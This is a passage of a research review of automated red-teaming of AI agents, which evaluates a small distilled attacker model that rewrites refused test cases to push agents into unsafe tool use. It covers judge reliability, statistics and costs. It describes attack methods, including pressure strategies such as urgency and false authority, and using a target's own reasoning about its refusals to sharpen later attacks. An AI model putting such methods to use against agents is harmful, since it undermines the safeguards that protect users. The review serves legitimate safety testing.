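A judge that is equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each have a true attack success rate of 50 per cent, and a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time on both. On the first system, the judge recognises 76 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 16 per cent of failures as successes, so the measured success rate is 46 per cent. On the second, it recognises 90 per cent of real successes and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failures as successes, so the measured rate is 60 per cent.

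The same could happen with two attackers on one target. The student may have learned in training what misleads GPT-4.1, while R1 had no such training. Labelling a separate sample of trajectories from each attacker would show whether the judge is biased towards one of them.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the same jailbreak. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, asked for ten verdicts on each jailbreak and counted a success only if all ten were positive. Success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The black-box loop that Chao and colleagues introduced, for example, fell from 96 to 80 per cent. When the researchers turned off the randomness in the judge's output, the ten verdicts always matched and the fall disappeared. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same throughout, which suggests that this noise distorts comparisons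 within a study less than comparisons between studies with different settings. However, the test set contained only ten prompts.

The correction formula divides by 1 − *f* − *m*, which is close to zero when the judge is little better than chance, so small errors in estimating *f* and *m* then produce large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. Estimating the rates well takes a lot of human labelling. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for a judge with a 30 per cent false-positive rate and a 10 per cent false-negative rate, when the observed rate is 30 per cent it takes about 200 labelled examples to bring the margin of error below five points either way, even with unlimited test cases.

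The formula cannot correct the judge's result when the judge finds nothing, because an observed rate of zero always gives a corrected rate of zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with commercial transaction agents in which the automatic judge reported no defects but human reviewers confirmed 23. An attacker that appears to have had no successes may therefore have succeeded in ways the judge cannot recognise, and the only way to find out is for people to read some of the transcripts.

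### Did the attack test the right thing?

A judge can be right that an agent did something unsafe even though the test no longer concerns the risk it was written for. During training, Zhou and colleagues therefore score how faithful each rewritten test is to the original. A rewrite earns 0.2 for keeping the kind of harm, 0.2 for keeping the sequence of tool calls, and 0.4 for keeping both the specific outcome and the harmful intent. Simple rules check the first two, and a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checks the third. Neither of the two success rates requires a high faithfulness score, so a success on an altered test counts in full. The study does not report how many successes were faithful.

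The original test cases may also be flawed. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a widely used set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts, on which an earlier study had reported success rates of 31 to 52 per cent without any jailbreak. They found that many were harmless, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of ten prompts about political activity; seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. GPT-5-mini failed on half of SIRAJ's seed test cases before any rewriting, which raises the question of whether those cases were flawed too. The human check of the judge is somewhat reassuring, because the researchers labelled whether the agent's behaviour was unsafe and mostly agreed with GPT-4.1.

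A test can also make an attacker look worse than it is if it doesn't match the attacker's instructions. Padmakumar and colleagues found that their trained attacker and the untrained model both scored zero on some new goals. The process that wrote the attackers' instructions had changed the details of these goals so much that the attacks no longer targeted what the automatic detector checked for.

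Liu and colleagues at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia made the most detailed study of these problems, auditing the rewards in their own red-teaming system. They assess separately whether an attack contained what it was supposed to and whether the target's response broke the particular rule under test.

The first question arises with attacks that must carry a given piece of personal data, possibly disguised, past a filter. Liu and colleagues compared several ways to check that the right value was present, using 800 examples from their own attacker and 1,200 adapted from a public dataset. The best was Jev, a commercial model built to make decisions instead of writing text. On their own examples, it wrongly accepted 2.5 per cent of the attacks in which the value was missing and wrongly rejected 3.0 per cent of those in which it was present. An older check based on a language model had accepted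 13.5 per cent of the invalid attacks. On the public examples, Jev wrongly accepted 1.5 per cent of invalid attacks and wrongly rejected 2.0 per cent of valid ones.

For the second question, the researchers used recorded exchanges that Anthropic's Opus 4.8 had already judged. They first measured how often other models agreed with its verdicts. Laya, a small model with 421 million parameters, agreed on 52.7 per cent of exchanges before it was trained on Opus's verdicts and on 92.3 per cent of 6,038 held-out exchanges afterwards. Jev agreed on 80.3 per cent.

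Agreement with Opus is a good measure only if Opus is right. The researchers therefore looked for attacks that Opus had judged successful even though its own explanation suggested that the response had broken a different rule, or none. They found 274, and one researcher confirmed by hand that every one had failed at its intended goal. Jev rejected 223 of them, or 81.4 per cent.

This set contains no real successes, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 100 per cent. The replay results allow a rough check on whether Jev is simply strict. Jev failed to confirm 33.5 per cent of all the successes Opus had recorded, so it rejected the known mistakes more than twice as often as it rejected Opus's recorded successes overall. This suggests that Jev can tell some of the false successes from the real ones. Laya's results on the 274 cases are not available, so its higher agreement with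 Opus might include agreement with Opus's mistakes.

The study does not show how common such mistakes are, because the researchers searched for suspicious cases instead of drawing a random sample. A single author reviewed the cases, and all the data came from one company. Still, 274 confirmed errors by a strong judge are enough to show that an attacker's recorded wins need to be checked against each test's goal.

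### Measuring variety

An attacker that always uses the same trick can have a high success rate and still miss most of a target's faults. Researchers measure the variety of attacks in several ways, and the results depend heavily on what they count.

One way to measure the variety of attacks is to compare their text. Padmakumar and colleagues used a small model to turn each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the average similarity between every pair of attacks on the same goal. A lower average means more varied attacks. By this measure, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones were also more varied. Rewarding variety sometimes improved both variety and success, but it made training unstable and some runs collapsed. Text similarity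 also mixes subject matter with technique, so the same false appeal to authority can look quite different in an email about banking and a web page about medicine.

When the target is an agent, a tester can measure variety by counting the different sequences of tool calls that the attacks produce. Zhou and colleagues report that 94.0 per cent of the student's sequences were unique, averaged over five versions of the target agent, compared with 95.7 per cent of R1's. They conclude that the student was not repeating similar attacks. But the attacker is instructed to keep the tool-call sequence of the seed test case, and GPT-5 had already made those sequences different from one another, so most of the variety comes from the seeds. An attacker that added the same urgent sentence to every test case could achieve a similar figure. The measure does show that the student's successes are spread over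 many kinds of task, but it is weak evidence that its strategies vary.

A more direct measure would record which of the 13 named strategies each successful attack used. The strategy names already appear in the student's reasoning, but someone would need to check that the rewritten test case uses them. Zhou and colleagues list the strategies but don't report how often each attacker used them. In their email agent example, the two rewrites each used four strategies, three of which were the same.

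The share of successes that depend on each strategy is more informative than a count of strategies used at least once. An attacker that relied on urgency for 88 of its 100 successes and used each of the other 12 strategies once would count as using all 13. The shares are particularly useful to a developer who wants to know how many attacks would still work after the agent learned to resist the most common strategy.

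### What a fair comparison holds equal

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. Rates from separate studies seldom meet the first condition, because the studies usually differ in their test cases, targets and numbers of attempts. The rates for a teacher and its student can meet it if one team tests both models.

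Both attackers need the same seed test cases and initial refusals, with the refusals coming from the same version of the target under the same instructions and settings. They also need the same number of attempts and the same information after each failure. The teacher needs a run that uses the four-heading instructions, because otherwise we can't separate the effect of training the student from the effect of the headings. Zhou and colleagues' main comparison follows this design closely.

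The two attackers were not equally prepared. The student trained on attacks that had worked against GPT-5-mini and then practised against the same model, while R1 received only instructions. That advantage is legitimate if the tester's purpose is to attack GPT-5-mini, but results on other targets are a better test of general skill. People would also need to label a sample of each attacker's successes, checking both the judge's verdict and whether the rewrite still tested the original risk.

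The number of test cases also limits what a comparison can show. With 193 refusals, a success rate near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points from sampling alone. Testing both attackers on the same cases allows a more precise comparison, provided the researchers report how many cases each attacker broke that the other missed. Suppose the student broke 18 cases that the teacher missed, and the teacher broke 10 that the student missed. The student leads by eight, and the two attackers find largely the same faults. If the numbers are 58 and 50, the student still leads by eight, but the lead is more likely to be chance, and a tester who used only the student would miss 50 faults that the teacher can find.

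## Does the small attacker match its teacher, and does the structure explain it?

On average, the distilled student does as well as its teacher, as far as Zhou and colleagues could measure with 384 test cases. They ran each attacker against agents built on three OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and o4-mini, then repeated the tests on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, adding instructions to put safety first. The table gives the success rate among refusals, in per cent, after up to three rewrites. The last column is the unweighted average of the five settings.

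| Attacker | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | o4-mini | Safety-first GPT-5-mini | Safety-first o4-mini | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-8B | 25.9 | 25.5 | 36.8 | 16.5 | 22.4 | 25.4 |
| Untrained Qwen3-8B with the four headings | 30.6 | 37.0 | 40.3 | 21.3 | 23.8 | 30.6 |
| R1 | 45.6 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 30.6 | 41.9 | 45.2 |
| R1 with the four headings | 50.3 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 36.5 | 48.1 | 50.7 |
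| Student after SFT | 48.2 | 53.3 | 58.9 | 33.0 | 47.1 | 48.1 |
| Student after SFT and RL | 49.7 | 54.3 | 64.3 | 37.2 | 50.5 | 51.2 |

In the published abstract, Zhou and colleagues report a 100 per cent improvement, from 25.4 to 51.2 per cent. The agents still refused in nearly half of the cases they had first refused.

### The fair rival is the teacher with the same headings

The abstract also reports that the student surpasses R1. The student beats R1 with its ordinary instructions by 6.0 points. But adding the four headings to R1's prompt raises its mean by 5.5 points, which reduces the student's lead to 0.5, and this version of R1 is the student's actual teacher. Zhou and colleagues give both comparisons in the body of the paper.

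In a later experiment that allowed more than three rewrites against GPT-5, the student's success rate kept rising, and faster than R1's. The experiment included only the easier comparison, R1 with the ordinary instructions, so the student's advantage could come from its training or from the headings alone.

The student's lead of 0.5 points over R1 with the headings comes from about six more successes in roughly 1,000 refused cases. The two published success rates imply that the agents refused about 193, 184, 129, 282 and 209 of the 384 seed test cases in the five settings. The student succeeded on one fewer of these than R1 on GPT-5-mini, two more on safety-first GPT-5-mini and five more on safety-first o4-mini. The two attackers tied on the other two targets.

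Differences this small are well within sampling error. The standard error of a success rate is the typical gap between the measured rate and the rate that unlimited similar test cases would give. For a rate *p* among *n* refusals, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For the student on GPT-5-mini, this is √(0.497 × 0.503 / 193), or about 3.6 percentage points. The difference between two attackers on that target has a standard error of about 5.1 points if their errors are unrelated. Averaging over the five settings reduces this to about 2.3 points if errors are also unrelated across settings.

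A lead of 0.5 points is about a fifth of that, so the result is a tie, which doesn't prove that the two are equally good. On the same assumptions, the results would fit a student that is really four points worse than its teacher, or five points better.

The lead over plain R1 has better support. The student was ahead in all five settings, by 2.1 to 8.6 points, and the average lead of 6.0 points is 2.6 standard errors, though no single setting is conclusive alone. The average may be less certain than this suggests, because all five settings use the same 384 seed test cases. If that sample happened to suit the student, it could have helped the student in every setting. In the worst case, where the errors in the five settings rise and fall together, the standard error is about 5 points and the lead is only 1.2 standard errors. However, both attackers faced the same cases, which usually makes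 a comparison more precise than these calculations assume.

The calculations also leave out random variation between training runs. The table has one trained model for each method, and a second run on the same data might have scored a point or two higher or lower.

### Two identical columns

The student and R1 with the headings have identical results on two of the five targets. On GPT-5, both scored 54.3 per cent among refusals and 78.1 per cent in total. On o4-mini, both scored 64.3 per cent among refusals and 88.0 per cent in total. Given the same refusals, the total rate follows from the rate among refusals, so the four matching figures amount to only two coincidences.

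These ties may be coincidences, or someone may have copied a pair of figures into the wrong row. Two equally good attackers whose successes were unrelated would tie exactly about 4 per cent of the time with 184 refusals and about 5 per cent with 129. They would tie exactly in at least two of the five settings about 2 per cent of the time. The true chance is probably somewhat higher, because two attackers tend to break the same easy cases. The two attackers used different average numbers of tokens on these targets, so at least the token figures come from separate runs.

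A reader who relies on the two columns should check them against the table in the EACL version, and preferably against the raw counts. The overall finding of a tie holds without them, since the student averages 45.8 per cent on the other three targets and R1 with the headings averages 45.0 per cent.

Two attackers with the same average may have different strengths. Zhou and colleagues therefore separated the test cases by the source of the danger. R1 with the headings did slightly better when the source was the user (59.9 per cent against 57.6), and the student did slightly better when it was the environment (48.9 against 46.5). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

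### How unusual is it for a student to catch up?

Distilled students often perform well below their teachers. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, the teacher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, completed 51.2 per cent of the WebArena tasks. Training raised the 9-billion-parameter student's score from 31.0 to 41.5 per cent, closing about half of the gap. On WorkArena, a set of tasks on a business platform absent from the training data, the student rose from 33.3 to 51.5 per cent, while the teacher scored 79.7 per cent.

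The small attacker was trained with RL and the web agent was not, but this explains little of the contrast. SFT alone raised the attacker's score from 30.6 to 48.1 per cent, which closed 87 per cent of the gap to its teacher's 50.7 per cent.

The more likely reason is that rewriting a test case is the narrower task, since the attacker is given the harm, the tool calls and the list of strategies. An attacker that had to plan its own tests from scratch might fall further behind its teacher.

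The test conditions were also fairly easy for every attacker. To save money, Zhou and colleagues ran the target models at their lowest reasoning effort, so the agents thought little before acting. This may be why GPT-5 was no harder for R1 or the student to break than the smaller GPT-5-mini. An agent that reasons for longer might notice the pressure in a rewritten message, and might notice it more often with one attacker than with the other. The researchers acknowledge that the simulated environments were also simpler than the large codebases, websites and file stores that real agents use.

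Newer models have replaced all three targets, so the success rates describe 2025 agents in a low-cost configuration. The ranking of the attackers is more likely than the rates to hold on current agents, but this has to be tested.

### Where the student's gain came from

Asking untrained Qwen3-8B to use the four headings raised its mean success rate by 5.2 points. SFT on R1's four-part summaries then added 17.5 points, and the final RL stage added another 3.1. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from imitating R1.

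The gain from RL is less certain than the gain from SFT. It was positive in all five settings, but the average of 3.1 points is only about 1.4 standard errors above zero. The gain was 1.5 points on GPT-5-mini, the model the student practised against, and 5.4 points on o4-mini. If RL had mainly taught the student the quirks of GPT-5-mini, the gain should have been larger on GPT-5-mini than on o4-mini.

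The evidence for rewarding the headings during RL is weaker still. A student trained without that reward did 1.2 points worse on average, but its total success rate on GPT-5-mini was slightly higher, at 75.5 per cent against 74.7.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a student on R1's raw reasoning, with no headings at any stage. It reached 37.9 per cent after SFT and 40.2 after RL, 5.0 points below its teacher, plain R1. The student trained with headings caught up with its teacher, even though that teacher was better than plain R1. With the headings, SFT closed 87 per cent of the gap between the untrained student and its teacher, compared with 63 per cent without them. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the structure helps the student learn the teacher's skill.

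That may be so, but the two students learned from different attacks as well as different layouts of reasoning, because R1 had made different choices under the two sets of instructions. The other versions of the training data help to separate the effect of the layout from that of the attacks.

### Tidier reasoning or better attacks?

All the students in the next table were trained with SFT on 1,950 successful attacks, without RL. They differ in what came before the rewritten test case in each training example, and in which version of R1 produced the training material.

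| What the student learned to write | Instructions R1 had used | Mean success rate among refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The rewritten test case only | Four headings | 36.4 |
| R1's raw reasoning, then the test case | Ordinary | 37.9 |
| The raw reasoning as GPT-5 rearranged it under the headings, then the test case | Ordinary | 40.7 |
| R1's full reasoning, then the test case | Four headings | 46.1 |
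| R1's four-part summary, then the test case | Four headings | 48.1 |

The first row suggests that a small model can learn much of the skill from examples of successful attacks, without any explanation of why they work. The right baseline is Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched off, which averaged 20.5 per cent when Zhou and colleagues tested it in the three settings without safety instructions. In the same settings, the student that had seen only finished attacks averaged 41.5 per cent, and the student with summaries averaged 53.5 per cent. If the first student answers without reasoning, as its training implies, copying successful attacks added about 21 points, and learning to write out a diagnosis and a plan added about 12 more.

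R1's raw reasoning seems to have been nearly useless as teaching material. The student that learned to reproduce it, at nearly 5,000 tokens per example, did only 1.5 points better than the one that learned no reasoning. The comparison is slightly biased against the raw reasoning, because the attacks paired with it came from plain R1, the weaker attacker.

When GPT-5 rearranged that reasoning under the four headings, keeping R1's ideas but changing their layout and length, the student's mean rose by 2.8 points. The rise appeared in all five settings, but it is only about 1.3 standard errors, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

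The improvement was larger when R1 used the headings while it reasoned. The student trained on those summaries did 7.4 points better than the one trained on GPT-5's rearrangement, a difference of more than three standard errors. Of the 10.2 points between raw reasoning and summaries, about 2.8 came with the rearrangement and the rest with everything that changed when R1 reasoned in the structure.

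The best explanation for the 7.4 points is that R1 found better strategies when it used the headings. Zhou and colleagues also give this explanation, noting that the rearranged version follows the headings well but still has the strategies of R1 without the structure. This fits R1's own results, where the headings made it a better attacker by 5.5 points without any training. A student would plausibly learn more from a better attacker's work.

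The length of the reasoning explains less of the gain from structure than it seems to. R1's full reasoning under the structured prompt is still long and often strays from the headings, yet a student trained on it reached 46.1 per cent, 8.2 points above the student trained on raw reasoning. Across the three targets without safety instructions, R1 also wrote only 8 to 18 per cent fewer tokens per test case with the headings, partly because it succeeded sooner.

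The summaries' average lead of 2.0 points over the full reasoning is also less reliable than it looks. Nearly all of it comes from GPT-5, where the student trained on summaries scored 53.3 per cent and the one trained on full reasoning scored 44.6 per cent. On the other four targets they were 0.3 points apart on average. The summaries are preferable because they are shorter, but they may not make a better attacker.

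### What the comparison mixes together

The split between 2.8 and 7.4 points is only approximate because several things changed at once, most importantly the attacks. The summaries came with attacks from R1 with the headings, while GPT-5's rearrangement came with attacks from plain R1. Some of the 7.4 points may therefore be due to the attacks rather than the reasoning before them. A student trained only on plain R1's attacks would have shown how much, but the only version without reasoning used the attacks from R1 with the headings.

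The selection of examples may matter too. Every version contains only successful attacks, but R1 succeeded more often with the headings, and its additional successes probably came from cases where it had failed without them. The examples with headings could therefore include harder cases, and a student might learn more from those.

GPT-5's editing may also have skewed the result, in either direction. To keep the rearrangement faithful, the researchers gave GPT-5 R1's reasoning without the test case that followed. A plan that GPT-5 has shortened may not lead exactly to the attack that comes next, and a student trained on such pairs would learn a weaker connection between plan and attack. In that case, 2.8 points understates the value of tidiness. But GPT-5 is a strong model and may have improved R1's reasoning as it edited, in which case 2.8 points overstates it.

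*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also suggests that how a structure is imposed matters. In the study, a teacher writes out reasoning for answers that are already known. When the teacher had to fill in a fixed set of fields, it wrote more paragraphs, and each tended to justify one action instead of advancing the argument. Asking for a structure in ordinary language avoided this. R1 was also asked in ordinary language to use its headings. A stricter template might have produced neater training data but worse attacks.

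A cleaner experiment would train three students on the same set of successful attacks by R1 with the headings. One would learn from the test cases alone, one from R1's own summaries and one from GPT-5's summaries of the same reasoning. The researchers have already trained the first two, which differ by 11.7 points. This is the firmest figure available for what the written reasoning adds, since both students learned from the same version of R1.

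### What other small students learn from

Studies using mathematics problems give reasons both to expect and to doubt that short reasoning is best for a small student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. Some models learned from long solutions with many second thoughts, and some from short, direct ones. The researchers then averaged each model's scores on five mathematics tests.

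The smallest models did better with short solutions. Compared with short ones, long solutions lowered the average of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 34.2 to 27.0, and that of a 3-billion-parameter model by 3.1 points. They raised the average by 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters, by 3.7 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and by 13.7 at 32 billion. Teacher size had a similar effect. The two smallest Qwen models learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one, while the 7-billion-parameter model did 6.6 points better with the large teacher.

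This evidence suggests that a student with 8 billion parameters is large enough to benefit from long reasoning and a strong teacher. The general lesson that small models need short reasoning therefore doesn't automatically apply to Qwen3-8B. It also doesn't fit the attackers' own results, in which the student learned well from long reasoning when R1 had used the headings and badly when it had not.

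Later work has not settled where the boundary lies. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) summarises research showing that small students learn better from short solutions, can get much worse after training on even a little long material, and do not always gain from the strongest teacher. *MI-Distillation* (2026) likewise finds that long reasoning often helps small students only a little and can work less well than concise reasoning. It recommends choosing examples by balancing how informative the reasoning is against how closely it resembles what the student would already write.

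*Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for Qwen3-8B itself, on questions that require evidence from several documents. Reasoning that gives only the conclusion leaves out the support for it, while a detailed derivation may include the support in a form that the student struggles to learn. The paper proposes having the student attempt the task first and then correcting its attempts, so that the training text stays close to the student's own way of writing. R1's summaries are a different compromise, between a bare test case and the full deliberation.

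There is a plausible mechanism for the harm that long deliberation can do. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, work out how strongly each token in a training example pulls on the student. If the student gives the correct next token a probability *p*, and each possible token *i* a probability *p*ᵢ, the squared size of the pull on its outputs is

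Σ*p*ᵢ² + 1 − 2*p*.

This is close to zero when the student already gives the token a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Ding and colleagues found that many of the unlikely tokens in a teacher's reasoning are self-talk, such as "Hmm" and "Wait". Li, Yue and colleagues similarly found that the words whose ranking changed most after training on long reasoning were mainly stylistic, including "wait" and "But". Much of the training on R1's raw reasoning may therefore teach the student R1's verbal style.

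In mathematics, however, removing the mannerisms made student models worse. Ding and colleagues wanted to let companies show users a model's reasoning without making it easy for competitors to copy, so they removed the self-talk and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that led to it. People who compared the two versions mostly found them about equally informative. Student models trained on the altered version did worse in mathematics, programming and science. Even one with 32 billion parameters fell from 54.2 to 46.9 per cent on a competition mathematics test.

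So a text can keep nearly all its information and still become worse training data. The change of order probably matters, because a model writes from beginning to end and does worse when it has to state a conclusion before working it out. The four headings keep the useful order by putting the diagnosis and the plan before the test case.

### Two meanings of structure

The well-known paper *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) argues that the structure of the reasoning matters to a student model and the content hardly does. Structure here means the logical order of the steps, including the places where the model doubts itself and goes back. It does not mean a set of headings, so the result supports the use of headings less directly than it may seem to.

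They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 4,618 long solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the solutions in various ways. The table gives the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| No training | 56.7 |
| Correct and undamaged | 66.3 |
| All with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
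| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the final written solution | 49.5 |

Training on wrong answers and nonsensical arithmetic lowered the student's score only slightly, although the score fell to 2.7 per cent when every digit was random. Putting the steps in the wrong order removed the whole benefit of training. In a separate experiment, training on short solutions from another source left the student worse than before any training.

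Two of these findings seem to conflict with the small attacker's results. In mathematics, keeping only the final write-up was one of the most harmful changes, yet R1's summary, which is much the same kind of write-up, was the best material for teaching attacks. Li, Cao and colleagues also found that content hardly mattered, whereas Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it mattered more than form.

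The difference between the tasks explains at least part of this. To solve a hard mathematics problem, the student has to try different approaches and catch its own mistakes, so it needs examples of both. In red-teaming, the rewriting loop corrects the attacker from outside, so a student can manage without examples of self-correction.

Li, Cao and colleagues deliberately tested training on wrong answers, but Zhou and colleagues kept only successful attacks, so their students never trained on R1's failures. The closest equivalent would be to train a student on well-organised attacks that had failed. If that student did nearly as well as the others, the headings would appear to matter more than they do now.

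### Templates suit some tasks better than others

In *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*, Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the most relevant test of templates on a student of about the right size. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to shorten a teacher's reasoning in four ways, from trimming unnecessary words to discarding the original order and rewriting everything in a fixed template. Their main student was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

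In mathematics, accuracy fell steadily as the rewriting became more drastic, and the template was among the worst methods. On general tests of science and professional knowledge, the template often matched the gentler methods and sometimes beat them. Lyu and colleagues suggest that rewriting can break the exact intermediate results that a mathematical derivation depends on. They suggest that a template can remove clutter from the reasoning on a general question without losing anything essential, because many lines of reasoning are acceptable.

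Choosing how to rewrite a risky task is more like the general questions, because several strategies may work on the same agent and no single intermediate result has to be right. A small benefit from GPT-5's rearrangement is therefore roughly what Lyu and colleagues' results would suggest. However, their general tests are multiple-choice questions, which are fairly different from writing a persuasive email.

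Lyu and colleagues also found that about 30 per cent of the steps in their long solutions were reflections or self-corrections, compared with under 1 per cent in the short ones. Yet deleting those steps worked no better than methods that did not target them. The repetition was spread through the whole text, which stated the main argument several times in different words. If R1's reasoning about attacks is similar, a four-part account can be far shorter than the original and still contain the argument once.

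They warn that students trained on shortened versions of long reasoning often still wrote at length when tested, so shortening the data saved less money in use than in training. The length of the training examples is therefore an unreliable guide to what a student will cost to run.

### Which heading does the work?

Zhou and colleagues compare using all four headings with using none, so their results do not show whether each heading is needed. They accept that another structure might be better. The second heading, on why earlier attempts failed, is the most likely to have changed R1's choices.

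*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026), a later study of agents, suggests that the diagnosis is important. It splits each round of an attack into two jobs, explaining why the last attempt failed and proposing the next one. The experiments compare an outside model doing both jobs, the target doing both, and the target explaining its own refusal while an outside attacker writes the next attempt. The authors recommend the last arrangement. When they removed the target's reasoning from the material available for the explanation, later attacks succeeded 6 to 17 percentage points less often.

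A better explanation of the failure therefore led to better attacks, even though a separate model still wrote them. The target in that study could draw on its own reasoning, whereas the small attacker must infer why the agent refused from its actions and replies. One could test how much the attacker's diagnosis contributes by training a student on the same attacks with the second heading removed from the summaries.

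## How much does distillation save, and when does it pay for itself?

If the student only matches its teacher, the case for training it depends largely on cost. Zhou and colleagues report how many tokens each attacker reads and writes per test case before it succeeds or runs out of rewrites. They don't report dollar costs, training time, or the tokens used by the target agents and judges. The dollar amounts below are therefore estimates based on the published token counts, providers' prices and some stated assumptions.

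The table covers attacks on GPT-5-mini. The token counts are published, and the last two columns are calculations.

| Attacker | Tokens read | Tokens written | Computation (student = 1) | Cost (US cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 6,618 | 9,939 | 7.7 | 2.47 |
| R1 with the four headings | 7,678 | 9,174 | 7.8 | 2.36 |
| Student after SFT and RL | 6,681 | 3,315 | 1 | 0.17 |

All three models process similar amounts of input because they receive the same kind of material. The student generates about a third as much text as R1 because it learned from R1's short summaries.

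The counts appear to cover only the test cases that the agent first refused. The student's 3,315 tokens equal about 2.2 responses of average length in its training data (1,479 tokens). The average would be much lower if it included the half of the cases that needed no rewriting. The costs here are therefore per refused test case.

### Why the saving in computation is nearer 8 than 84

R1 has 84 times as many parameters as the student, Qwen3-8B, but it uses only a fraction of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528*, each of these layers has 256 experts to choose from and uses eight, plus one that processes every token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) states that the underlying model uses 37 billion of its 671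 billion parameters for each token. Qwen3-8B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token.

Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter. With R1 using the four headings, the ratio for a refused test case is therefore

(37 × 16,852) / (8 × 9,996) ≈ 7.8,

where the larger numbers are the total tokens read and written. The same calculation gives 7.0 for attacks on GPT-5 and 8.2 for o4-mini. About 4.6 of the 7.8 comes from the active parameters, and the rest from the student's shorter output.

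This approximation leaves out the extra work of handling long texts and treats reading and writing as equally demanding. Written tokens usually cost more to serve, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one at a time. Counting only written tokens would raise the ratio to about 13.

The ratio of 84 still matters for memory. Different tokens use different experts, so a server has to keep all 671 billion parameters available even though each token uses only a small fraction of them. R1 therefore needs a server with many cards even if it writes only one attack a day.

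### What the student saves at hosting prices

Most testers would rent R1 from a hosting company. DeepInfra's *DeepSeek-R1-0528* page listed an updated version of R1 at $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.15 per million written in June 2026. OpenRouter's *Qwen3 8B* page listed the student's base model at $0.05 and $0.40 in March. At these prices, R1 with the headings costs about 14 times as much as the student per refused test case.

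Cheaper tokens account for most of the saving. Even if the student wrote as much as R1, its teacher, it would cost about 0.41 cents per case, nearly six times less than R1. Structured reasoning shortens the output, which reduces the cost by a further factor of 2.4.

Distillation saves little money in absolute terms. GPT-5-mini refused about half of the test cases in the researchers' sample. At that rate, it would refuse about 966 of the full 1,920 seed test cases. Attacking those refusals would cost about $23 with R1 and $1.60 with the student, a saving of about $21.

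The saving is a smaller share of the whole testing bill, because each attack also needs a run of the target agent and a verdict from the judge. These cost about the same whichever model wrote the attack, so switching attackers barely changes them. They add about $29 to a full pass on the low assumptions set out in the next part, and about $155 on the high ones. Replacing R1 with the student would therefore reduce the total by about 41 per cent on the low assumptions and 12 per cent on the high ones.

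Renting a trained student is also less simple than renting its base model, because few hosts will sell a customer's own model by the token at the base model's price. The tester may have to rent a card by the hour instead. xpay's *DeepInfra Pricing* lists an H100, a common data-centre card, at $1.79 an hour in May 2026. At that price, the student is cheaper than R1 only if the card handles more than 76 refused cases an hour, or about 70 tokens a second, which is a modest speed for an 8-billion-parameter model on an H100. But to reach the table's 0.17 cents per case, the card would have to handle about 1,080 cases an hour. If the target agents are slow, the tester could pay for a card that is mostly idle.

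### The training bill

R1 already exists, so the tester doesn't pay for its development. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* estimates that training the underlying model alone cost $5.6 million, assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The tester pays to generate example attacks with R1, check them, and train the student.

The target agent had to be run and judged once on each of the 9,600 seed test cases for training. If it refused half, as in the later test sample, R1 attacked 4,800 cases. The mix of first, second and third rewrites in the SFT data and a success rate of about one half suggest an average of about 2.3 rewrites per refused case. At that success rate, R1 would have produced about 2,400 successful attacks, which is consistent with the 1,950 that the researchers used. The procedure allows at most three rewrites of each of the 9,600 cases.

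SFT itself costs about $3. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and five passes through the examples involve about 44 million tokens if each prompt has about 3,000. That is about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly an hour and a half on one H100 at a realistic speed.

RL is more expensive because each of the student's 28,200 attacks (six for each of 4,700 prompts) requires a run of the GPT-5-mini agent, a verdict from GPT-4.1 and a faithfulness check by GPT-4.1-mini. The training computation alone would take only a few hours on one GPU, but the GPUs also have to generate the attacks and may sit idle while the agents run.

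The estimate uses these prices per million tokens read and written: $0.25 and $2 for the target, from OpenAI's *GPT-5 mini* page; $2 and $8 for the main judge, from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* page; and $0.40 and $1.60 for the faithfulness judge, from OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 mini* page. The amounts of text are assumptions:

- In the low case, an agent run reads 5,000 tokens and writes 500, and each judge reads 2,000 and writes 100.
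- In the high case, an agent run reads 30,000 tokens and writes 3,000, and each judge reads 10,000 and writes 500.

| Cost | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
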